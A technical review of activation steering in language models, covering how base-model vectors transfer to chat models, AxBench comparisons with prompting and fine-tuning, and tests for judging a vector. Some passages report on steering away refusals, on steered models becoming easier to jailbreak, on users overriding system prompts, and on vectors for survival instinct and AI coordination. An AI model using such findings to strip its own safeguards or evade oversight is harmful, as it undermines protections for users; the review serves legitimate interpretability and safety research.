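| *Small Vectors, Big Effects* | Mathematics (trained vectors) | Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, both directions | Solving problems | Gains of 0.94 and 0.55 forward, 0.38 and 0.36 backward |
| *Small Vectors, Big Effects* | Mathematics (trained vectors) | Llama-3.1-8B, both directions | Solving problems, same template | Gains of 0.74 forward, 0.28 backward |
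| *Small Vectors, Big Effects* | Mathematics (trained vectors) | Llama-3.1-8B, both directions | Solving problems, different templates | No effect |
| Ward and colleagues | Backtracking | Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-R1-Distill, forward | Open-ended reasoning | About as good as native |
| Ward and colleagues | Backtracking | The same models, backward | Open-ended text | No effect, nor from the native vector |
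| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Four character traits | OLMo-3-7B to Instruct, forward | Open-ended, own chat format | Works |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Character traits | Apertus-8B to Instruct, forward | Open-ended, own chat format | Works, but evil only from late checkpoints |
| *The Assistant Axis* | Acting as an assistant | Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, backward | Completing self-descriptions | Shifts towards helpful human roles |

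One proposed explanation is that directions for things learned in pretraining carry over, while those for behaviour added in post-training don't. Du and colleagues draw roughly this distinction, putting truthfulness and factual knowledge in the first group and refusal in the second. Their results and the persona vectors both fit this explanation.

Whether a behaviour appears before post-training is a poor guide to whether its vector will still work afterwards. The base model did not backtrack even when steered, so backtracking came from later training, yet the base model's vector controlled it in the resulting model. The base version of Gemma 2 9B already refused some requests, but its refusal vector had almost no effect in the chat model.

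Post-training can also make a behaviour much more common even when there are other ways to produce it. *Many Biases, One Circuit*, which made the base model give in to biasing cues more often by adding the average shift from SFT, also tested a vector taken entirely from the base model. The researchers averaged the base model's activations after eight ordinary turns of dialogue and subtracted the average without those turns. With this vector added, the base model gave in 53% or 62% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 87% or 88% for the shift from SFT and 18% without steering. Some of what SFT seemed to add was already available in the base model when the text looked like a conversation.

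The other explanation is that results depend on the layer and the test format. The evidence that format matters is strong. Changing the template eliminated the benefit of the base model's mathematics vectors in Llama's Instruct model. In OLMo-3-7B's base model, a vector for evil extracted from descriptions of Alex raised the trait score by 11.2 points on similar descriptions, 21.5 on dialogue and 6.7 on stories. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured the OLMo effects within one model, so format can change a result a lot even without transfer between models.

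But the persona vectors passed an open-ended test in a chat format, so such a test does not always prevent transfer. The choice of layer is also unlikely to explain why the refusal vectors failed in Llama-3.1-8B. Du and colleagues took them from layer 11 of 32. Transfer worked best at layers 10 to 15 in Llama 2 7B, which also has 32 layers, and the backtracking vectors worked best near layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B itself.

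The source of the vector seems at least as important as either explanation. The successful forward vectors for personas and backtracking came from text that displayed the behaviour, and the Llama 2 vectors came from answers that did. The unsuccessful refusal vectors came only from requests. Researchers could test whether this matters for refusal by adapting Ward and colleagues' method. They would have a chat model write refusals and ordinary answers to the same harmful requests, record the base model's activations on both, and subtract the average for the answers from the average for the refusals. The base model would not need to refuse anything, and the harmfulness of the requests would largely cancel out. If that vector worked in the chat model on open-ended requests, that would suggest the earlier failures had more to do with how researchers had extracted the vectors than with what post-training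 had changed.

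## Comparing steering with prompting on an instruction-tuned model

How useful a transferred vector can be depends partly on how native vectors compare with prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared native steering vectors with prompting and fine-tuning in instruction-tuned models, and prompting performed best. Some later methods have matched prompting on the same benchmark, but none of them uses difference-in-means, the method behind most refusal vectors.

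### How AxBench works

The task is to make a model bring a given concept into its answers to unrelated requests while still answering them. The concepts range from the Golden Gate Bridge to error messages about system calls. Wu and colleagues took them from labels that other language models wrote for SAE features. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. Papers in this area sometimes call the steered model the "base LM" even when it is instruction-tuned, which is easy to misread as a claim about base models.

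Each concept comes with 144 training examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contain the concept, and the other 72 are Gemma's own ordinary responses to other instructions. The methods use this material differently:

- Difference-in-means contrasts the two sets of responses.
- Fine-tuning trains on the responses with the concept and ignores the others.
- An SAE needs none of the examples, because each concept is already the label of one of its features, and that feature's direction serves as the steering vector.
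- For prompting, GPT-4o-mini reads the concept's description and writes an instruction to include it, sometimes with examples. This text goes in front of the user's request.

To test a method on a concept, the researchers drew 10 requests from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of ordinary user instructions, and generated responses of up to 128 tokens. They ran each steering vector at 14 strengths. They used five of the requests to choose the best strength for that concept, a step prompting doesn't need, and the other five to calculate the score.

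GPT-4o-mini then judged each response on three points: whether it includes the concept, whether it relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. It gave 0, 1 or 2 for each, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Suppose someone asks how to sort a list and the steered model writes a fluent paragraph about the Golden Gate Bridge that never mentions sorting. The response scores 2 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. The ordinary average would be 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0 because one of the scores is 0. If the response had partly answered the question and earned a 1 for the instruction, the harmonic mean would be 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

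This rule suits steering because a strong enough vector can almost always force a concept into the text, but doing so makes the text worse in other ways. Increasing the strength lowered the instruction score for every steering method that Wu and colleagues used.

### The original scores

The scores in the table are averages over the two layers tested in each model. The last column gives results from a separate test of how well each method detects a concept in existing text.

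| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Steering, average | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 | 0.695 |

LoRA and LoReFT are both light fine-tuning methods. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weight matrices, while LoReFT trains small matrices that edit the activations of the prompt's tokens.

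Most responses steered with difference-in-means or SAEs failed on at least one criterion. The judge gives whole numbers, so a response that gets no zeros has an overall score of at least 1. The average of 0.239 for difference-in-means therefore means that at least 76% of responses got a zero because they left out the concept, ignored the request or were not fluent. For SAEs, the figure is at least 83%. By the same reasoning, between 11% and 55% of prompted responses failed, so prompting was not fully reliable either.

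Prompting also gained much more from a larger model. Its score rose by half from the 2B to the 9B model, while the scores for difference-in-means and SAEs did not change and ReFT-r1's fell slightly. The obvious explanation is that the larger model follows instructions better, which helps prompting directly but does little for a vector added to the activations. The two models were tested on different lists of concepts, though, so size may not account for all of the change.

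ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns one vector w for each concept and trains it jointly for detection and steering. It measures the concept's strength at each token as a = ReLU(hᵀw), the dot product of the activation h and w, with negative values set to zero. During training, the method averages the k largest values of a in the text and adds w to every activation in proportion to that average. It adjusts w to make the model more likely to write the responses that contain the concept, and penalises values of a outside the top k so that a is above zero at few tokens. To steer with the trained vector, the researchers add it at a chosen strength, as they would a difference-in-means vector.

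ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means use the same intervention, so ReFT-r1's advantage (0.543 against 0.239) must come from the direction. But training a vector is not enough by itself, since a simpler trained vector, which the researchers optimised for the same responses at a fixed strength, scored only 0.026.

### Detection and steering

Difference-in-means had the highest detection score, 0.942. This score is the probability that a method gives a higher value to a random response containing the concept than to a random response without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The lead of difference-in-means over ReFT-r1 and a trained linear probe was not statistically significant, and all three detected concepts very well. However, the linear probe was one of the worst methods at steering, with a score of 0.098.

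When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

Vectors can also steer well but detect concepts poorly. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reports that trained vectors scored 0.867 for steering on 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-2B, but 0.571 for detection, not much better than guessing. Settings that improved steering made detection slightly worse.

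A direction can separate two sets of texts without being one that the model uses to produce them. Detection in AxBench may also be fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words, without using Gemma's activations, scored 0.914. Differences in writing style could explain part of this, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses with the concept and Gemma wrote the ordinary ones. A difference-in-means vector from these examples would represent those differences as well as the concept. That might not harm detection, but steering with the vector would also push the model in an irrelevant direction.

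A direction found in a base model can therefore work well as a detector in a chat model and still fail to steer it.

### Which model the SAEs came from

AxBench extracted or trained nearly all its vectors in the same instruction-tuned model it steered. The exception was the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, which Wu and colleagues explain in a footnote were trained on the base model because none were available for the instruction-tuned version. The 2B scores for SAEs therefore reflect both how well SAE features steer and how much effectiveness they lose when moved from the base model to the instruction-tuned one.

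The 9B tests help separate the two. The researchers state in an appendix that the layer-20 SAE was trained on the instruction-tuned 9B model. They do not say this about the layer-31 SAE, but according to the footnote they used base-model SAEs only for the 2B model, so it was presumably trained on the instruction-tuned model too.

If transfer were the main reason for the poor results, the SAEs trained on the chat model should have done much better. They did not:

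| Model and layer | SAE trained on | SAE score | Difference-in-means score | SAE score as a share of difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | Base model | 0.177 | 0.297 | 0.60 |
| 2B, layer 20 | Base model | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.85 |
| 9B, layer 20 | Instruction-tuned model | 0.191 | 0.322 | 0.59 |
| 9B, layer 31 | Instruction-tuned model (presumably) | 0.140 | 0.158 | 0.89 |

The last column adjusts for differences between the two Gemma models by using a method native to both. By that measure, the base model's SAEs did about as well in the 2B model as the chat model's SAEs did in the 9B model. Most of the weakness therefore seems to come from steering with SAE features, and the change of model seems to reduce performance only slightly. This fits the earlier finding that base SAEs usually reconstruct chat models' activations well.

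This is still weak evidence that the features transfer without loss. All the SAE scores are close to the bottom of the scale, which leaves little room to see a further loss, and the two models differ in size and in their SAEs. Another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests there may be some loss. It used clamping, which sets a feature to a chosen value instead of adding its direction to the existing activations. Clamping scored about 0.06 in the 2B model and 0.12 in the 9B model. Clamping relies on the SAE to measure the feature's current value correctly, so a mismatch between the SAE and the model could hurt clamping more than it hurts addition. But clamping did worse than addition in both models, and the difference in size could explain the 9B model's higher score. A cleaner test would be to train an SAE on the instruction-tuned 2B model and compare it with the base model's SAE on the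 same concepts.

#### Vectors moved between the 2B and 9B models

AxBench also tests whether steering vectors transfer between the two instruction-tuned models. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 vectors for the same thousands of concepts in both models. They then learned an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that converts one model's vectors into the other's, and tested it on 500 held-out concepts. The converted vectors scored 0.541 in the 9B model, compared with 0.630 for native ones, and 0.444 in the 2B model, compared with 0.509.

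An unsteered model rarely mentions the concept, so its score should be close to zero. On that assumption, the normalised gains are about 0.86 and 0.87. These are surprisingly high, given that the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions.

Both models were instruction-tuned, so the experiment does not directly test transfer from a base model to a chat model. But it suggests trying a learned map when a base model's vector fails in the chat model. Researchers have so far copied such vectors across unchanged, assuming that the coordinates still match. A learned map might correct for a systematic shift in the coordinates, although learning one would require vectors for a great many behaviours in both models. The map would not help if the base model's vector represented the wrong thing.

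### Whether prompting is a fair rival

In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench that defends SAEs, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train instruction-tuned models to follow instructions. Nobody has trained these models to respond sensibly to a vector added at layer 20.

This is a weak objection to the practical conclusion. People use instruction-tuned models, and anyone who does can prompt them with almost no effort. A method that needs access to the model's activations and a set of training examples should offer something that a prompt doesn't. Jørgensen and Hansen largely accept this. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is mainly useful for research.

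The objection is much stronger when researchers use the scores as evidence about what a model represents. A low score shows only that adding the vector is a poor way to get a fluent, relevant answer that includes the concept. The model may still represent the concept, and the vector may still capture it.

The comparison also favours steering in some ways. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept but did not try to improve the prompt that GPT-4o-mini wrote, and a better prompt might well score higher. Most later studies have kept the original prompting score as a fixed target while improving their own methods. One used at least 72 trial runs to find good settings for each combination of method and training objective.

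### Whether the SAE features were badly chosen

Another objection is that AxBench tested the labels of the SAE features more than the features themselves. If a label is wrong, the vector will fail to produce the labelled concept even if it steers the model well towards something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this explains at least part of the poor result.

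Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by labelling features in a new way. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active in posts with one tag and inactive in the rest. They dropped tags with too few posts and features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They then steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B by clamping each feature at a separately chosen strength.

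On several forums, the features scored roughly 0.6, about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, while the original SAE features scored less than 0.2. Prompting still did better, but the gap mostly closed on the concept score alone, so the features usually produced the topic that their new label described. They still lacked mainly fluency or relevance to the request.

This is good evidence that poor labels caused much of the original failure. The comparison with LoRA is less reliable because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts. Forum tags are simpler than many AxBench labels, and prompting also scored higher on them, so LoRA might have improved too if tested on them.

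Other researchers had already obtained better results by choosing features for their effect on the output. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 0.546 for such features on the 9B model's layer-20 concepts, compared with 0.191 for the original features. Prompting still scored higher on the same concepts, at 1.075.

The judge also makes mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found responses that clearly matched the label but received a 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher scores than GPT-4o-mini on some points. The trial gave no clear evidence that the judge favours one method over another, but it was too small to rule this out.

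### Later methods

Steering has improved considerably since AxBench, and the best methods now match or exceed the original prompting score. The table gives each method's score, then the prompting score on the same concepts.

| Method | Intervention | 2B: method / prompting | 9B: method / prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues) | One vector in one layer | 0.633 / 0.698 | 0.630 / 1.075 |
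| RePS (Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*) | One vector in one layer | 0.756 / 0.698 | 0.892 / 1.075 |
| PrOSV (Bao and colleagues) | One vector in one layer, at a few prompt tokens | 0.803 / 0.698 | 0.905 / 1.075 |
| HyperSteer (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*) | A new vector for every request | 0.742 / 0.731 | 1.091 / 1.075 |
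| A-Const (Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*) | One vector in every layer | 0.783 / 0.731 | 1.053 / 1.075 |
| A-PSR (Heyman and Vandeputte) | One vector in every layer, with a strength that varies by token | 0.871 / 0.731 | 1.120 / 1.075 |

A single steering vector can now beat prompting in the 2B model. In the 9B model, the best single-layer vectors score about 0.9, still clearly below prompting. Only methods that do more than add one fixed vector in one layer have matched prompting in the 9B model.

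#### Better training for a single vector

RePS and PrOSV keep the simple form of a steering vector but change how it is trained. RePS uses pairs of responses to the same request, one with the target concept and one without. It trains the vector so that adding it makes the first response more likely, and removing its direction makes the second more likely.

PrOSV learns the strength together with the direction, so it needs no later search for a good strength. It adds the vector only to a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, not to the model's response. The score depends heavily on how the strength is trained. With the same training objective in the 2B model, a vector scored 0.072 when trained at a fixed strength of 1, 0.663 when trained at varying strengths, and 0.736 when the strength was learned. A low score for one kind of vector is therefore poor evidence of what vectors in general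 can do.

Results in larger models are mixed. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested RePS on 100 concepts in two newer Gemma 3 models. Prompting still scored higher in both, by 1.486 to 1.230 in the 12B model and by 1.547 to 1.269 in the 27B model. Bao and colleagues found that PrOSV scored higher than prompting in Qwen2.5-32B, by 1.102 to 1.060, also on 100 concepts. The two studies used different vectors and models, so it is unclear whether prompting's lead grows with model size in general or only in the Gemma family.

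#### Vectors that depend on the input

HyperSteer trains a second network to produce the steering vectors. This network takes a written description of the concept and the chat model's activations on the current request, and outputs a vector for that request. Sun and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 concept descriptions.

In the 9B model, HyperSteer scored 0.016 higher than prompting, but only on concepts from its training. On new concepts, it scored 0.934 and prompting scored 1.091. The lead on familiar concepts could be chance, because when *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* compared two methods on 500 AxBench concepts, the uncertainty in the difference was about 0.025 either way.

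Heyman and Vandeputte started by studying what a prompt does to the activations. They ran the same response through a model with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed some tokens' activations strongly and hardly affected others, unlike an ordinary steering vector, which pushes every token equally. A-PSR imitates this with a strength that depends on the activation at each token:

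h → h + α · ReLU(hᵀw + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, w and b determine how strongly to apply it to this token, and α sets the overall strength. Each layer has its own z, w and b, which the researchers trained to bring the activations without the prompt as close as possible to those with it.

A-PSR has the best score in the table and beats prompting in both models, mainly because its responses include the concept more often. In the 2B model, however, they are noticeably less relevant to the request. Most of the gain in the 9B model seems to come from steering every layer, since A-Const, which steers every layer with constant strengths, scores 1.053.

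This success does not extend to every task. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B followed 86% of instructions about format, such as how many sections to write, when they were in the prompt, compared with 72% for the best version of their own method. A-PSR also needs a prompt to imitate during training, so it builds on prompting rather than replacing it.

#### Scores that are not comparable

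*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reports the largest lead over prompting, 1.51 to 1.05 in the 2B model and 1.52 to 1.24 in the 9B model. Its method trains one set of small additions to the model's attention weights for all concepts, so the model has to tell from its input which concept to include. The comparison is therefore more like comparing an ordinary model with one that has had extra training in following requests to include a concept.

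Their scores are also on a different scale from the others. The overall figures equal the harmonic mean of the three average scores, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages. Suppose a method's responses are all perfect except that half leave out the concept. Under AxBench's method, the complete responses score 2 and the rest score 0, for an average of 1. The three average scores are 1 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and their harmonic mean is 1.5. This difference could explain much of why prompting scored 1.05 here and only about 0.7 in the original tests of the 2B model. The lead over prompting may be real, but 1.51 isn't directly comparable with A-PSR's 0.871.

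### What AxBench did not test

AxBench includes no base models, so it can't show whether steering beats prompting on models that haven't been trained to follow instructions. Prompting would probably lose some of its advantage on those models, but perhaps not all, since a system prompt alone made the base model Pythia 12B refuse far more often.

The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a steered model still answers correctly, so two methods with similar AxBench scores can differ greatly in how much they reduce accuracy. Bao and colleagues gave grade-school maths problems to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B while steering it towards unrelated concepts. The model solved 93% of the problems without steering, 89% with a steering prompt, about 67% with PrOSV, and less than 9% with vectors added to every token.

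Vectors have a clear advantage when users try to undo the steering, which the original tests also did not cover. Wu, Yu and colleagues used vectors and prompts to keep concepts out of a model's responses. When nobody interfered, prompting did this better in Gemma-3-12B, scoring 1.297 against 1.035. They then tried 20 simple rules and had the user tell the model to ignore its system prompt. The vector scored 0.870 and the better of two prompts scored 0.427. Prompting also did worse in the larger models, presumably because models that follow instructions better also follow the user's instruction to disregard earlier ones. Bao and colleagues likewise found prompting the least robust method when a request included an instruction to leave out the steered concept.

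AxBench also leaves out refusal, and its scores for other concepts are a poor guide to it. A model scores well by answering a request and mentioning something extra, so a vector that made it refuse every time could easily get a 0 for following the instruction, and therefore a 0 overall.

Du and colleagues' results with the native vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show that difference-in-means is also much better at controlling refusal than its AxBench score would suggest. A prompt could probably induce refusals just as well, since chat models can follow an instruction to refuse everything. Removing refusals with a prompt would be harder, because developers train these models to keep refusing harmful requests even when the user tells them not to. Removing refusals may therefore be one of the few tasks where a difference-in-means vector beats an ordinary prompt, but this can't be confirmed from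 AxBench.

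## Checking a steering method before relying on it

AxBench scores are averages over hundreds of concepts in two models, so they are a poor guide to whether a particular vector will do a particular job. Anyone relying on a vector has to test it. The tests below start with those that can rule a vector out early.

1. Test in the model that people will actually use, with its own prompt format and the requests it will receive, because a vector's effect can change with any of these.
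2. Compare the vector with the model's native vector and with random vectors of equal length. The native vector gives a ceiling for this kind of steering, and the random ones give a floor, which is the effect of any push of that size.
3. Choose the layer and strength separately for each model, using requests that are not in the final test. Otherwise a good vector may fail just because it is too weak or in the wrong place.
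4. Run both addition and ablation, because a vector that can cause a behaviour may play no part in how the model normally produces it.
5. Let the model answer freely and score the content of its answers, because a shift between two printed options may not carry over to free text.
6. Put as much effort into a prompt and into fine-tuning as into the vector, and also test the vector on top of the prompt. These are the methods people would otherwise use.
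7. Measure what the model loses, because a vector can damage abilities that have nothing to do with its target.
8. Look at the results request by request, because a good average can hide many requests on which the vector does nothing or backfires.

Steps 1 to 5 mainly test whether the two models share a representation, and steps 6 to 8 test whether steering with it is worthwhile. If the native vector fails at step 2, there is little point in continuing with that extraction method.

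### Setting up a fair test

Testing a steering method on a closely related model is not a safe substitute for testing it on the target model. *Genesis Steering* selected examples that Tülu-3-8B had probably seen in training. Vectors built from these examples steered Tülu-3-8B better than vectors built from random subsets of the same size. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model, they did worse than the vectors from random subsets.

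The effect of a random direction also differs between models. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls refusal by rotating activations within a plane. Replacing that plane with a random one had little or no effect on five of six models, but it did affect the sixth. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies when models decline to answer, found no clear change in behaviour when it added random directions at increasing strength. This is the desired result because it suggests that the real vector's effect comes from its direction rather than its strength. That control used only one run, though, and it is better to average over several random vectors.

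Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built a stricter baseline by randomly splitting the training examples into two groups and subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. The resulting vector is unrelated to the concept but still lies along directions in which the activations commonly vary. Because the two averages nearly cancel out, it is usually short and needs scaling up to the length of the real steering vector.

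*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) gives an easily copied procedure for choosing the layer and strength. The researchers tried strengths of 1 to 5 at two layers and kept the combination that expressed the target trait most strongly while the answers' coherence averaged at least 75 out of 100. They then searched around that strength in steps of 0.1. The minimum for coherence is important because stronger steering can make answers less coherent. When Bas and Novak (2025) steered towards 50 behaviours for *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, the target trait typically grew stronger up to a moderate strength and then weakened, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

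The transferred and native vectors should each get the same search for the best layer and strength, and the random vectors should match the transferred vector's final length. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), which includes base models, searches for a layer and strength in each model separately. Panickssery and colleagues, however, looked for the best layer at one fixed strength, and they acknowledge that different layers may need different strengths. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the same prompts they used to score it, and they say this may make their results somewhat optimistic.

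If the goal is only to make a model refuse more, adding the vector is a sufficient test. Showing that two models share a mechanism also requires ablating the vector's direction and comparing the result with ablating a random direction in the same layers.

### What a multiple-choice test leaves open

Many steering studies measure how a vector shifts a model's preference between lettered answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a shift follows the meaning of the answers or just the letters. The study used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours in particular settings as taboo, normal or expected. The researchers extracted vectors from prompts in which A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. If a vector represented "expected" rather than the letter C, it should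 favour whichever letter stood for "expected" after the change.

When the letters changed, steering mostly kept favouring the original letter rather than the intended meaning. With the original letters, steering shifted the model's preference by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale, averaged over four instruction-tuned models. After the change, the shift towards the original letter was still between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift towards the intended meaning was between −0.97 and 2.18. A component with 15.4% of the vectors' squared length accounted for 96.3% of the letter effect. On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, however, the shift followed the meaning more than the letter.

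Gao and colleagues also tested Panickssery and colleagues' published vectors on open-ended questions in Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat. The refusal vector strongly affected the choice between answer letters but had no detectable effect on refusal in free answers (−0.13, 95% interval −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector lowered the letter score by 0.48 but made the free answers clearly more sycophantic. A multiple-choice test can therefore suggest an effect that free answers don't show, and it can also miss a real one.

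Scoring refusal by content means sorting free-form answers into at least four groups: refusals that cite harm, refusals for other reasons, compliance and nonsense.

### Comparing with a prompt

Panickssery and colleagues tested steering and system prompts together in Llama 2 13B Chat. The scores below are the average probability the model gave to the answer showing each behaviour, over 50 two-option questions.

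| Behaviour | Neither | Steering | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring a smaller reward now | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

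For the first five behaviours, steering and prompting together did better than either alone. For refusal, adding the vector to the prompt lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.92. With only 50 questions, that drop could be due to chance, but steering showed no benefit over prompting alone. Testing steering alone would not have revealed this, because the vector raised refusal when there was no prompt.

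Some of the prompts were weak baselines. The one asking for hallucination slightly reduced it (0.52, against 0.54 with no prompt). Panickssery and colleagues tried several prompts and accept that better ones may exist, but they argue that steering has the advantage of needing no hand-written prompt. That advantage matters much less now that another language model can write the prompt, as in AxBench. Giving both methods equal effort would mean, for example, trying 14 wordings of the prompt if the vector is tried at 14 strengths, and choosing both on the same practice requests.

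Steering also tends to add less when the prompt is good. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) used steering to improve generated text in languages with little training data. For most models, the gains shrank once the prompt contained a few examples, although Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 2 27B seemed to benefit from combining the two. A gain measured without such a prompt may therefore overstate how much steering helps someone who would write one anyway.

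The behaviour makes a difference too. Bas and Novak compared steering with a simple role prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each trait out of 100:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

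Some researchers conclude that a steering vector can strengthen a general disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly found that prompting was stronger overall and that steering matched or beat it only for the broadest targets. Refusal is a broad disposition, so steering should work relatively well on it.

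### Comparing with fine-tuning

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weights to Activations* that comparisons with fine-tuning are less common. Panickssery and colleagues made one with Llama 2 7B Chat, which they fine-tuned on the same kind of multiple-choice questions they used to build the vectors. GPT-4 rated the model's open-ended answers, and the corrigibility score rose from 2.82 to 4.70 with steering, 6.49 with fine-tuning and 7.28 with both.

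Fine-tuning scored higher than steering on five of the seven behaviours. The exceptions were sycophancy and preferring a smaller immediate reward. On sycophancy, the fine-tuned model's score fell from 0.58 to zero, so training on lettered answers did not always carry over to free text. For refusal, adding the vector to the fine-tuned model lowered its score from 5.34 to 4.42.

The researchers did not optimise the fine-tuning, so it could probably have performed better. It took ten minutes on two graphics processors, while extracting a vector took less than five minutes on one. For a model of this size, fine-tuning is quick enough to include in the comparison.

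### Steering and prompting in base models

Prompting should be less competitive with steering in base models, but no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the two directly on an unmodified base model.

Three studies offer only limited evidence about steering base models. *Steerable by Design* (2026) includes Pythia-2.8B, a base model with no official instruction-tuned version, but fine-tuned it before steering. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steered both base and instruction-tuned models to choose different software tools, but did not compare steering with prompting. Steering was ineffective in its 270-million-parameter base model, so steering may get weaker in base models too. Bas and Novak don't specify whether they used the base or instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

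Older results are mixed on whether steering adds anything to prompting. Stolfo and colleagues' format vectors helped the Gemma 2 base models even when the prompt already contained the instruction. In Pythia 12B, however, a system prompt left no room for improvement in refusal.

A fair test would use the prompts that suit base models best, such as a transcript or a series of worked examples, because instructions put a base model at a disadvantage. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) has a suitable design that varies the number of examples in the prompt and the steering strength together. Running that design on a base model and its chat version would show how many examples it takes to match the effect of a given vector in each.

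### Measuring what the model loses

Yang and colleagues measured the side effects of 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The measures included fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). No steering method in either model both expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting and kept overall side effects as low. This includes A-PSR, which had beaten prompting on AxBench. The overall figure weights eleven measures equally, so anyone who cares about only some of them should check those separately.

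Difference-in-means did badly. In the 2B model, it raised the concept score by 0.31 on a two-point scale while lowering relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. Prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. Checking only the concept score would have missed how much worse the difference-in-means vector did when the researchers put the requests in four other languages. Its effect on the concept stayed about the same, but the losses more than doubled, to 0.61 for relevance and 0.58 for fluency.

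A small drop in a benchmark score can also be a larger loss than it looks. Panickssery and colleagues report that steering had no significant effect on MMLU, whose questions they rewrote to have two options. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.59 with the refusal vector added and 0.57 with the hallucination vector subtracted. Guessing would score 0.50, so the unsteered model was only 0.13 above chance. Adding the refusal vector removed nearly a third of that margin, and subtracting the hallucination vector removed nearly half.

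For refusal, general benchmarks are not enough. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They checked three things:

- general abilities, such as fluency and mathematics
- closely related behaviour, in this case whether the model still refused harmful requests
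- whether that related behaviour survived jailbreaks.

The steered models largely passed the first two checks but became much easier to jailbreak, even when the steering method was designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests. The first two checks alone would have made the steering look safe.

### Measuring the spread across requests

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed study of how much a vector's effect varies from one input to the next. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets. For each question, they steered at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line relating steering strength to the model's preference for the target answer. The slope is positive when the vector works as intended and negative when it has the opposite effect.

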